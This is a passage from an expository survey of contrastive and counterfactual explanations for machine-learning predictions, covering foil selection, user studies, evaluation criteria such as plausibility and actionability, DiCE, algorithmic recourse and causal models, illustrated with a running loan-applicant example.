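In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) use background statistics to infer what a user expects. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests on its features, and the standard explanation lists the results of those tests. Maruf and colleagues add a comparison when one of the case's feature values, taken alone, would suggest a different class.

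Their example is a tree that predicts which children a nursery will accept. It predicts priority acceptance for a child who already has good childcare, average health, and parents with challenging jobs. The foil is the waiting list, because it is the most probable class given good childcare. Among all the children with good childcare, 54% went on the waiting list and only 11% got priority. The explanation starts with those figures, then adds that, among children of average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority.

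Maruf and colleagues define four types of conflict:

- A feature value points to a particular other class, and the tree used that feature.
- A feature value points to a particular other class, and the tree ignored that feature.
- A feature value makes the predicted class look unlikely without pointing to a particular alternative.
- A feature value supports the predicted class, but the tree ignored that feature.

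They tested the explanations on 83 people, of whom 41 saw nursery cases and 42 saw predictions about whether customers would leave a telephone company. Each person guessed the outcome, saw the tree's prediction, and compared an explanation of the conflict with the standard one. In the nursery cases, people preferred the conflict explanation in 112 of 205 comparisons and the standard one in 45. In the telephone cases, they preferred the conflict explanation in 117 of 252 comparisons and the standard one in 78.

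The advantage was clearer when the prediction surprised people. In the telephone cases, they preferred the conflict explanations only when they had expected a different outcome. In the nursery cases, they preferred the conflict explanations either way, but those who had expected the tree's prediction found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in them. Explanations based on the fourth type of conflict, in which the outcome is expected, did worst. In the telephone cases, people chose them 14 times and the standard explanation 20 times.

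The conflict explanations averaged 60 words and the standard ones 29, so length may explain some of the preference. The participants had also just seen the statistics behind each supposed expectation. Maruf and colleagues call these expectations plausible and don't claim that users hold them.

People's goals for a prediction also affect which alternative interests them. In a second study, Maruf and colleagues gave 89 people invented patient profiles with a predicted risk of heart disease. Participants whose goal was to understand or change the prediction favoured asking which changes would produce a different one. When the goal was to keep a low-risk prediction, the top question was which changes would leave it as it was.

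### Predicting the user's answer

Buçinca and colleagues predict the foil from the answers other people have given. They also measured whether the resulting explanations improved people's own decisions, which is a harder test than asking what people prefer. Their system has four modules:

- The task model chooses the AI's recommendation, which is the fact.
- The human model predicts what a typical person would choose, which is the foil.
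- The contrast module finds the respects in which the fact is better than the foil, and any in which it is worse.
- The presentation module, a large language model, turns this into prose and fills small gaps with common knowledge.

The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, and the human model predicts that most people would choose resistance training. According to the contrastive explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An explanation without a foil, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", covers the intensity of pilates, Natalie's goals and her preferences.

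Both models score an exercise by how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, but they weight these factors differently. The task model's weights came from an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, who made 322 comparisons between exercises. The human model's weights came from 100 choices by 20 online workers. The contrast module multiplies each exercise's features by the expert's weights and subtracts the foil's results from the fact's, much as in the pneumonia example. In tests on new data, the human model correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would favour only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

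The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control its mistakes. The AI was right in 10 of 14 tasks (71.4%), whereas people working alone were right about 30% of the time. In the other four tasks, the AI recommended the wrong answer that the human model rated highest, and the foil was the next most likely wrong answer.

The researchers recruited 800 adults in the United States and kept 628 after excluding those whose response times or answers suggested they weren't paying attention or had misunderstood. Each participant did five tasks alone, 14 tasks in one of five conditions, and then five more alone. The results below adjust for how well people did on the first five.

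| Condition | Correct in the final five tasks, alone | Correct in the 14 tasks | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the user's own answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | 31% | – |

People who saw predicted foils learned more than those who saw unilateral explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). The gap was 8 percentage points, which is less than half a question on the five-question test. The effect of predicted foils compared with no AI was 0.65 standard deviations. The effect of unilateral explanations was 0.30, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

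The evidence that the foil has to be a good one is weaker. Predicted foils beat random ones by 6 points, an effect of 0.26, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the random foils were too reasonable to make a strong comparison, because almost any exercise on the list would do the fictional person some good. A medical treatment chosen at random, by contrast, would often be absurd.

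The result for the condition that used people's own answers is harder to explain. If people learn because the explanation corrects their own mistake, this condition had the ideal foil and should have scored highest. Its score of 43% did not differ significantly from the scores for predicted foils or unilateral explanations. One possible reason is that participants whose answer matched the AI's got a unilateral explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts. People in this condition also felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than those who saw predicted foils.

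While the AI was helping, people were no more accurate with one type of explanation than with another. They were right 54% to 58% of the time, although accepting every recommendation would have given them 71.4%. When the AI was wrong, they were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI on the same tasks. Contrastive explanations did not reduce this overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the foil in those tasks was even worse than the AI's wrong answer, which made the wrong answer look good by comparison. The AI's mistakes were also ones that people tend to make themselves, which may have made them harder to notice.

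Predicted foils helped some people more than others. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% in the final tasks, against 42% for those who scored low. How competent people felt was almost uncorrelated with how much they had learned (0.01), which is a reason for caution about preference studies such as that of Maruf and colleagues.

The participants were laypeople learning simple facts about exercise, and they took the final test in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains last or whether experts would learn the same way in their own field. Buçinca and colleagues expect less benefit in tasks such as hiring, where there are fewer facts to learn. They also think a model of each user's own past choices might predict better foils than a single model of the average person, but they haven't tested one.

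## What makes a contrastive explanation good

Even after a program has chosen a foil, many different changes to the input may lead to it. Researchers compare these changes on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Requirement | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The changed input produces the foil | Share of suggested changes for which it does |
| Closeness | The change is small overall | Sum of the changes, each divided by that feature's spread |
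| Sparsity | Few features change | Number of features changed |
| Plausibility | The changed input could occur | Average distance to the nearest past cases |
| Actionability | The person could bring the change about | Whether the change respects a list of fixed features and permitted ranges |
| Diversity | Several suggestions differ from one another | Average distance between pairs of suggestions |
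| Stability | Similar people get similar explanations | Difference between the explanations for similar inputs |

Anyone with access to the model can easily check validity by running the changed input through it, but finding a valid counterfactual is harder. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used a published method to search for counterfactuals in three datasets. The method found valid ones for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset, and 25 of 60 people in a heart disease dataset.

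Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, define plausibility as a high probability that the changed input belongs to the distribution of real inputs in the foil's class. For a loan, the changed application should resemble those of people who repaid. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so researchers measure the changed input's distance to past cases, or check whether a separately trained model also assigns it to the foil's class.

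Making an explanation actionable requires information that the data may not contain. Altmeyer and colleagues use limits on the values a feature can take and on whether it can change. Age, for example, can only rise, and they suggest it may be best to treat it as fixed because few people can wait many years for a better decision.

### Several suggestions at once

A single suggestion is of little use to someone who can't follow it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore proposed DiCE, which searches for k changed inputs c₁ … c_k together. It minimises

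(1/k) Σ yloss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises suggestions that miss the foil, y, and the second penalises distance from the real input, x. K is a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j)), one for each pair of suggestions. Its determinant, det(K), is 0 if two suggestions are identical and approaches 1 as all the suggestions move apart. For two suggestions a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)².

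DiCE averages the distance over the features. For the loan applicant, "five more years in the job" and "six more years in the job" are 0.11 apart and have a diversity of 0.19, while "five more years in the job" and "20 thousand more income" are 1.22 apart and have a diversity of 0.80.

The penalty for missing the foil disappears only when the model's score reaches 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. With the weight Mothilal and colleagues put on distance (λ₁ = 0.5), the best single suggestion for the applicant is ten more years in the job, although five would be enough to reach the foil. The formula leaves out sparsity because a count of changed features is hard to minimise in small steps. DiCE can reduce that count afterwards by undoing small changes, as long as the output remains the foil.

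On four datasets, almost all of DiCE's suggestions were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. The suggestions were also more diverse than those of simpler methods, but further from the original input. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that no method can maximise both diversity and closeness. The closest possible set would repeat the single closest suggestion.

DiCE is still in use. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on it.

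### Where the criteria conflict

The applicant has an income of 30 thousand, two years in the job and a debt ratio of 40. The table below shows four of the changes that would get the applicant approved. The cost is the weighted distance from the applicant, as Wachter and colleagues defined it, and the last column uses the same distance measure for the three customers the lender approved.

| Change | Features changed | Cost | Distance to nearest approved customer |
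|---|---|---|---|
| 5 more years in the job | 1 | 1.67 | 3.75 (Joan) |
| 20 thousand more income | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 (Nadia) |
| 16.7 points less debt | 1 | 2.08 | 0.42 (Ruth) |
| 4 thousand more income, 1 more year and 10 points less debt | 3 | 1.98 | 1.98 (Ruth) |

Five more years in the job is the smallest change, but it is useless to someone who needs the loan soon. It is also the least plausible of the four, because no approved customer is much like someone with an income of 30, seven years in the job and a debt ratio of 40. Cutting debt alone is the most plausible change and the most expensive. Three customers are far too few to measure plausibility properly, but the same conflict can arise with thousands, because closeness favours inputs that resemble the refused applicant and plausibility favours those that resemble approved customers.

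The last row replaces one large change with three small ones. The applicant might manage all of them in about a year, whereas a pay rise of two-thirds is rare. A method that changes as few features as possible would never return the three small changes.

Sparsity can also conflict with stability. Suppose the form accepts at most seven years in a job, and the lender's explanations may change only one feature. The applicant's explanation is still five more years in the job. Someone identical except for an income of 29 thousand would need 5.25 more years, which would put them over the form's limit, so their explanation is 21 thousand more income.

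Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that some requirements can never hold together. Their nine axioms concern what an explanation consists of and how much it guarantees. These matters are more basic than closeness, plausibility, actionability, diversity and stability, which are not among the axioms.

In their example, a classifier picks an outing for a friend. It picks the beach if the day is hot. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. Consider three of the axioms:

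- Success: every case gets at least one explanation.
- Feasibility: an explanation consists of values that the case already has.
- Sceptical Validity: replacing those values with any others always changes the output.

On a hot day, the explanation "hot" meets both Feasibility and Sceptical Validity, because any other temperature rules out the beach. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier picks the cinema. No explanation of that choice meets both axioms, because the classifier would still pick the cinema if the friend liked climbing, if the day were mild, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. A method that always obeys both axioms must therefore sometimes return no explanation, which violates Success.

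Success is also incompatible with Novelty and Strong Validity combined. Novelty allows only values that the case doesn't have, and Strong Validity requires every case with those values to get a different output. "Seven years in the job" doesn't meet Strong Validity, because the lender would still refuse someone with seven years, an income of 30 and a debt ratio of 80. It meets Weak Validity, which requires only that the output changes for this applicant.

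Amgoud and Cooper identify seven incompatible sets of axioms. They prove that each other combination has at least one method that satisfies it, as long as the combination respects the cases in which one axiom implies another. Nearly all existing methods, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method, satisfy Novelty and Weak Validity. Criteria such as closeness and plausibility then narrow down the explanations that these two axioms allow.

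The theorems therefore don't show that closeness and plausibility must conflict. Amgoud and Cooper do point out that requiring actionability can violate Success. For example, if the applicant can't wait, earn more or pay off debt, there is no valid advice to give.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

The most serious disagreement is about how to explain a prediction when the model relies on something absurd. The argument for faithfulness is that an explanation should give the actual reason for the model's output, so replacing an absurd reason with a sensible one makes the explanation wrong. Mothilal and colleagues consider it an advantage of counterfactuals that they are always true of the model, because they come directly from its outputs. LIME's linear model, by contrast, only approximates the model it explains.

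The argument for plausibility is that users want to understand cases that can arise, and an input that could never occur does not help them do that. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but meaningless. They also show an artificial recording of brain waves that is about ten times closer to the original than a real recording from the other class. The artificial one contains a spike that makes it unlike the real data. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either recording plausible.

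Both arguments have a weak premise, because an explanation can be true of the model and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg found this with text classifiers in which one part selects words and a second part classifies the text using only those words. The selected words are a faithful explanation in the usual sense, because the second part has no other input. But the first part can encode an answer in the positions of the words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to predict a classifier's output from the positions alone. For one classifier of film reviews, this model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the classifier used the positions, but nothing in its design prevented it from doing so.

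The argument for plausibility assumes that an impossible input reveals nothing about possible ones. This fails when a model has learned a spurious cue, a feature that happened to accompany the outcome in the training data but has no real connection with it. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia. Staff scanned all the pneumonia patients with a portable machine that prints a marker in the corner of the picture. Every training scan has both a shadow on the lung and a marker, or neither. The model's score is

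s = 1 × shadow + 4 × marker − 3

and it reports pneumonia if s is at least 0. The training data gave no reason to prefer the shadow to the marker, and the model happens to rely mostly on the marker.

For a scan with both the marker and the shadow, s is 2. Removing the marker would lower s to −2, and the model would no longer report pneumonia. Removing the shadow would lower s only to 1, so the model would still report pneumonia. Removing the marker is therefore the smallest change that produces the foil, and an engineer who saw this explanation would know that something was wrong.

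A plausibility filter rejects that explanation because the filter relies on the same training data that caused the model's fault, and no scan in that data has a shadow without a marker. The only valid change left is to remove both: "The model would not have reported pneumonia if there had been no shadow and no marker." This is true of the model, but a doctor would probably assume that the shadow was decisive and the marker incidental. The doctor is the person best placed to notice the fault, and would miss it.

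Filters for actionability can hide faults too. Mothilal and colleagues used DiCE on a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of bail applicants in the United States. One applicant would have got bail if they had been white, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony. Applicants can't change their race, but the first explanation is a sign of possible racial bias. DiCE lets users list features that must stay fixed, and listing race would have hidden this evidence. Keane and colleagues cite research in which explanations that avoided features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more.

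Auditors and affected people seem to ask different questions, at least when the affected people want advice. An auditor wants to know what the model responds to, so even an absurd change to the input is informative. A borrower who wants a loan next year needs changes that are possible. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between using an explanation for advice, for debugging and for disputing a decision. A borrower who disputes a refusal needs the same information as an auditor. If race made the difference, an explanation about debt would conceal the best grounds for a complaint.

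Altmeyer and colleagues propose changing the model instead of filtering its explanations. They point out that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones. They use a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which the changed input must produce the foil and also fit what the model has learned about the foil's class. Their training procedure aims to make faithful counterfactuals plausible too.

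Plausibility may not help users. Liedeker and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer in which people learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. The setting was abstract, so the participants may have had little sense of what was plausible.

### Tests on people

Researchers have rarely tested these criteria on people. Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found that only 36 included a user study. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on users and seven compared it with another method. Many of the studies had too few participants or used poor statistics.

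Mothilal and colleagues used a program as a substitute for users. Given the original input and up to ten counterfactuals, it assigned each new case the class of the nearest example. It predicted the model's outputs about as well as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. This suggests that a few counterfactuals contain a lot of information about the model, but people may not be able to use that information as the program did.

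Existing tests give limited support to the usual criteria. In experiments at the University of Ulm, according to Keane and colleagues, people rated explanations with two or three changed features well above those with only one. The applicant might therefore prefer the three small changes to the five-year wait.

Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. They compared the average ratings with seven standard measures, including closeness, sparsity and distance to the training data. Only one measure correlated significantly with the ratings overall, at 0.31. It compares the changed input's distance from past cases of its new class with its distance from past cases of other classes. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

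The results also differed between datasets. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity, and they found no pattern for heart disease. The direction of these preferences is less certain than the weakness of the overall correlations, because 1 was the best rating and 4 the worst, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scores. The study was also too small to detect modest effects reliably.

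Ratings don't show whether people understand the model. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested understanding by asking 127 people to predict the output of an app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Participants made 40 predictions with feedback, then 40 more without it. During the first 40, one group saw counterfactual explanations, for example that three units of alcohol instead of four would have put John under the limit. Another group saw causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the result.

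| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points compared with showing only the result, or fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. They did not improve accuracy significantly more than causal explanations did. People were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones and trusted them more, but neither score was significantly higher than the control group's. Judging by satisfaction and trust alone would therefore have overstated the advantage of counterfactual explanations over causal ones.

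The kind of feature also affected accuracy. People made better predictions about gender and whether the driver had a full stomach than about weight or drinking time, and they improved with practice only on the first two. Warren and colleagues note that no existing method prioritizes features with a few distinct categories. All three features in the loan model are numeric, which may make its explanations harder to learn from.

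In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rule-based and example-based contrastive explanations in a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the results, neither kind made people better than a control group at predicting the correct dose. The rules did help people identify the feature that had decided the advice, and people who saw them felt they understood the system better. But participants tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

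Satisfaction and understanding can also diverge in the other direction. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals made people better at predicting a model's decisions without reliably making them more confident. It also describes a study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve predictions.

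Some newer studies still measure only preference. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, to compare counterfactual and causal explanations of events in a smart home. Some of the counterfactuals were short and suggested a specific change that would fix the problem. In one scene, however, none of the relevant conditions could change, and the two explanations differed only in their wording.

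## Building domain knowledge into the explanation

The loan formula treats all changes alike. It would approve an applicant who halved their debt overnight, or one who stayed in the same job for five years without a pay rise. To keep explanations realistic, someone who knows about jobs, pay and debt has to add that knowledge to the method that produces them. Researchers have added it in four forms:

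- limits on how each feature may change
- causal links, through which a change to one feature alters others
- a vocabulary, so that the explanation uses the field's concepts instead of raw columns or pixels
- a list of the features that the reader understands

All four leave the model unchanged. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), a review, also covers knowledge that developers build into the model during training. Counterfactual training, a method from 2026, builds in limits on how input features can change.

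### Limits on what can change

Researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for advice on how to get a better decision from a model. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a decision by altering features they can act on. They search for an action, a, which lists the change to each feature:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

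Domain knowledge goes into A(x), the set of actions open to someone with features x. If a feature is immutable, its only permitted change is zero. Some features can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. A count, such as the number of credit cards, must stay a whole number. A rule can also link features, for instance by allowing at most one feature in a group to change.

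For linear models such as the lender's, Ustun and colleagues write this as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature has a list of permitted changes, including no change. A solver picks one entry from each list so that together they make up the shortfall in the score while minimising a cost function.

Suppose the applicant wants the loan within a year, and a loan officer thinks these changes are possible in that time:

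| Feature | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| Income | Up by 0 to 5 thousand, in whole thousands |
| Years in job | Up by 0 or 1 |
| Debt ratio | Down by 0 to 12 points, in whole points |

The applicant's score is one point too low, so the changes must satisfy

0.05 × (rise in income) + 0.2 × (extra years) + 0.06 × (fall in debt ratio) ≥ 1

If each change is again divided by its spread and the results are added, the solution with the smallest total is the earlier combination of 4 thousand more income, one more year in the job and 10 points less debt. None of the permitted changes would be enough alone or in pairs.

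If the officer lowers the limit on debt to 9 points, the applicant's best possible score is −0.01, so the lender would refuse them whatever they did. The solver can prove this, whereas an ordinary search for counterfactuals that finds none leaves open whether one exists. In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the best action or prove that there was none.

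The proof depends on the limits set for each feature. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits on features such as income, because tight ones could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a person has no recourse. Loose limits allow drastic advice, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million, but such advice is easy to spot because its cost is high. For audits, they measure cost by how many percentiles a feature must move within the population, so a cost of 0.25 means that the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more.

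Ustun and colleagues audited nine models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. They assumed that customers could change only their spending, payments and education, and that education could only rise. The models had similar error rates but differed in the strength of a penalty that removes features during training. With a weak penalty, everyone the model refused could get credit by making some permitted change. With stronger penalties, some people could not, and the median difficulty score for those who could rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether the person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with a record of recent defaults.

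This kind of audit answers a different question from Miller's. Ustun and colleagues say that the actions they compute do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction. The applicant's ten-point cut in debt is part of the easiest permitted plan, and a different limit on pay rises would change that cut even if the model stayed the same.

### When one change leads to another

The limits above still treat the features as independent. Suppose pay in the applicant's job rises by 2 thousand a year. Each extra year then adds 0.2 to the score directly and another 0.1 through income, so the applicant needs 3.3 more years instead of five.

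Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore look for the cheapest action instead of the closest changed input. They rely on a structural causal model of how the features affect one another, and solve

minimise cost(A) subject to f(x_A) = approved and A is feasible

In an intervention A, the person sets one or more features to new values. x_A is the person's full set of features after those changes have affected the others. To calculate x_A, suppose that income = 20 + 2 × years + u, where u is everything else that affects pay.

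1. Find u from the applicant's record. An income of 30 after two years means that u is 6.
2. Set the years in the job to a new value, such as 5.33.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on the years, keeping u at 6. Income becomes 36.67, and the score becomes 0.

The first step makes the answer specific to the applicant, who earns 6 thousand more than the equation would otherwise predict.

Only the years count towards the cost, because the applicant does nothing extra to get the pay rise. The cost is 1.11, compared with 1.67 for the five-year wait. But the new input is further from the applicant's real one, at a distance of 1.78, because income has changed as well. A method that minimises distance can therefore miss the easiest action.

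Karimi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender approves the loan if the salary plus five times the balance is at least $225,000. The closest counterfactual is $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these are enough for approval. By the paper's measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

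The researchers also tested the method on real credit data, using 50 people whom the model had turned down. Following advice from the closest counterfactual required on average 39% more effort than the least demanding intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures assume the causal equations were right. The researchers drew the causal graph themselves and fitted straight lines to the data.

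Ignoring causes can also make advice fail. A farming team might read that a higher rice paddy would have a better yield, but if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of height, moving uphill might not improve the predicted yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on the closest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if the features a person acts on have no effect on any others.

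A causal model also allows more precise limits on which features can change in an explanation. For example, nobody can directly change their credit score, so a simple list of actionable features would leave it fixed. But the score may rise after a person saves more, and the explanation should account for that. Race is different because no action can change it, directly or indirectly.

The person's action may break a causal rule. Someone who borrows money from relatives to increase their bank balance will have more than the savings equation predicts, but can still save 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore let an intervention either replace a causal link or add to its effect. They criticise an earlier method, by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, for penalising any feature whose value departs from its causal equation. That penalty would discourage the method from suggesting the loan,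 but would not apply to changes in features with no causes in the model, such as age or birthplace.

### What happens when the causal model is wrong

All of this requires the true causal model, which people rarely have. The causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, is usually the easier part of the model to get from experts, but it may have missing or false arrows.

Suppose the debt ratio is total debt divided by annual income, so the applicant owes 12 thousand. If the debt stays the same, a higher income also lowers the ratio. Three people could then draw three different graphs and each recommend a different wait. The table shows the applicant's score after each wait, depending on which graph is correct.

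| Links in the graph | Recommended wait (years) | Score if pay never rises | Score if pay rises but the ratio stays at 40 | Score if pay rises and the ratio falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Years raise income | 3.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Years raise income, and income lowers the ratio | 2.28 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0 |

A graph that lacks a real link makes the applicant wait too long, and one with a false link leads to another refusal. A missing link causes only a delay here because every missing effect would have helped the applicant. In the rice example, the missing effect works against the farmers.

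Even when the graph is right, the equations may be wrong. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a person's action affects other features, recourse can't in general be guaranteed without the true equations, however much data is available. The proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions for all observations and experiments but different predictions about what would happen to a particular individual. An experiment can show how a group responds to a change, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change.

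They propose two ways to give reliable advice despite this. One considers many possible equations and recommends an action that works for most of them, with a safety margin. For example, if the applicant's annual raise could be anywhere from 1 to 3 thousand, a cautious recommendation would be to wait four years, which is enough even if the raise is only 1 thousand. The other estimates the average effect of the action on people similar to the applicant. It makes no assumption about the form of the equations, but it doesn't predict what will happen to this particular applicant.

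The researchers compared these methods in a simulated loan market with seven features, including education, savings and income. They had written the equations that governed the simulation, so they could check whether the advice worked.

| Equations used for the advice | Advice that worked: logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
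| Best-fitting straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Best-fitting curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% |

The columns show three types of lending model. A best-fitting equation tends to do badly because the least demanding advice puts people only just over the decision boundary, where a small error is enough to get them refused. The safety margin made the advice somewhat more demanding. For the logistic regression, the average cost was 18.0 with many possible curves, compared with 15.8 with the true equations.

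Karimi and colleagues gave every method the correct causal graph, so the experiment doesn't show how well the cautious methods work with a wrong one. Averaging over possible equations for income wouldn't help the applicant if the graph had left out the link between income and debt. Extracting a causal model from data is also very challenging, according to the review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

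### Explaining in the field's own terms

An explanation can be correct and suggest a possible change but still use the wrong vocabulary. "Reduce your debt ratio by 16.7 points" is harder to follow than "Pay off 5 thousand of your debt", although the two are equivalent for someone who earns 30 thousand and owes 12 thousand. The problem is worse with images, where the model's features are individual pixels.

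In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller gives the example of a program that identifies a picture of a crow. If someone asks why it chose crow rather than magpie, the program should mention the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. To do this, it needs concepts such as "white colouring" and a way to tell which ones apply to the picture. People can label the picture by hand, or a second program can detect the concepts. If the second program makes a mistake, the explanation will be easy to read but wrong about the picture.

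A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "this bird has a white belly". An ontology adds general statements about how concepts are related, such as "every crow is a bird". *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) uses a knowledge base of this kind to produce counterfactuals. ELH is a simple logical language for describing concepts, and the classifier is a description written in it.

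Suppose the classifier calls anything a magpie if it is a corvid, a member of the crow family, and is partly white. The knowledge base has one general statement, that everything with a white belly is partly white. It also lists three facts about the bird in the picture: it is a corvid, it has a white belly, and it has a long tail. The method then works as follows:

1. The user requests a change to the classification, in this case that the bird should no longer count as a magpie.
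2. The method considers adding or removing facts about this bird. The general statements stay the same.
3. It removes only facts that the knowledge base lists. "Partly white" isn't on the list because it follows from the white belly, so the method has to remove the white belly instead.
4. After each set of changes, it checks whether the classification has changed as requested.
5. Among the sets that succeed, it chooses the one with the fewest additions and removals. This number is the edit distance.

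Two answers are equally short here: the bird would not be a magpie if it had no white belly, or if it were not a corvid. The tail doesn't matter. Someone who asked "Why a magpie rather than a crow?" would want the answer about the belly, since crows are also corvids. Edit distance doesn't separate the two answers because it counts each fact as one change, even though a bird without a white belly is much closer to the picture than a bird from another family. Choosing between them requires a foil or another measure of how similar the concepts are.

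The ontology also saves experts from writing the same rule many times. If a hospital's knowledge base states that every bacterial pneumonia is an infection, an explanation can move between the two terms without a separate rule for each patient. However, the classifier in this method already uses the knowledge base's concepts. An explanation of a neural network that works on pixels would still depend on how well the concepts match what the network has learned.

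### Features the reader understands

A vocabulary that suits a specialist may not suit a patient. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient at risk of diabetes. The closest counterfactual might be to lower their blood sugar by 0.5 g/L and eat 50 g more carbohydrate, but a patient who understands only exercise and weight would prefer "run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg".

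The method, called KICE, starts from E, a list of features that the user knows. Its cost for a changed input e is

Σ (x_i − e_i)² + λ Σ (x_i − e_i)², with the second sum only over features not in E

The first sum is the usual distance. The second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for changing features unfamiliar to the reader. When λ is 0, the reader's knowledge has no effect.

Suppose the applicant understands income and time in the job but not the debt ratio. If the distance is again in units of each feature's spread, raising λ from 0 to 9 has this effect:

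| λ | Extra income (thousands) | Extra years in job | Fall in debt ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The explanation is now mostly about familiar features, but the total squared distance has risen from 1.19 to 1.53. The explanation still includes a small change in debt, which the applicant doesn't understand, because a squared penalty makes such changes small without removing them.

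Jeyasothy and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict limit because changing the familiar features alone may not be enough to reach the foil. KICE searches for the explanation by generating random inputs close to the real one, spreading them further along the familiar features than along the others. If none of them changes the output, it tries a wider region.

The same framework can express Ustun and colleagues' limits as a penalty that is zero for permitted actions and very large for all others. It can also penalise features that the reader already knows, which is the reverse of KICE. A specialist who has already considered a patient's weight and exercise may learn more from an explanation that uses other features. So the developer has to know what the reader wants from the explanation, as well as which features the reader understands.

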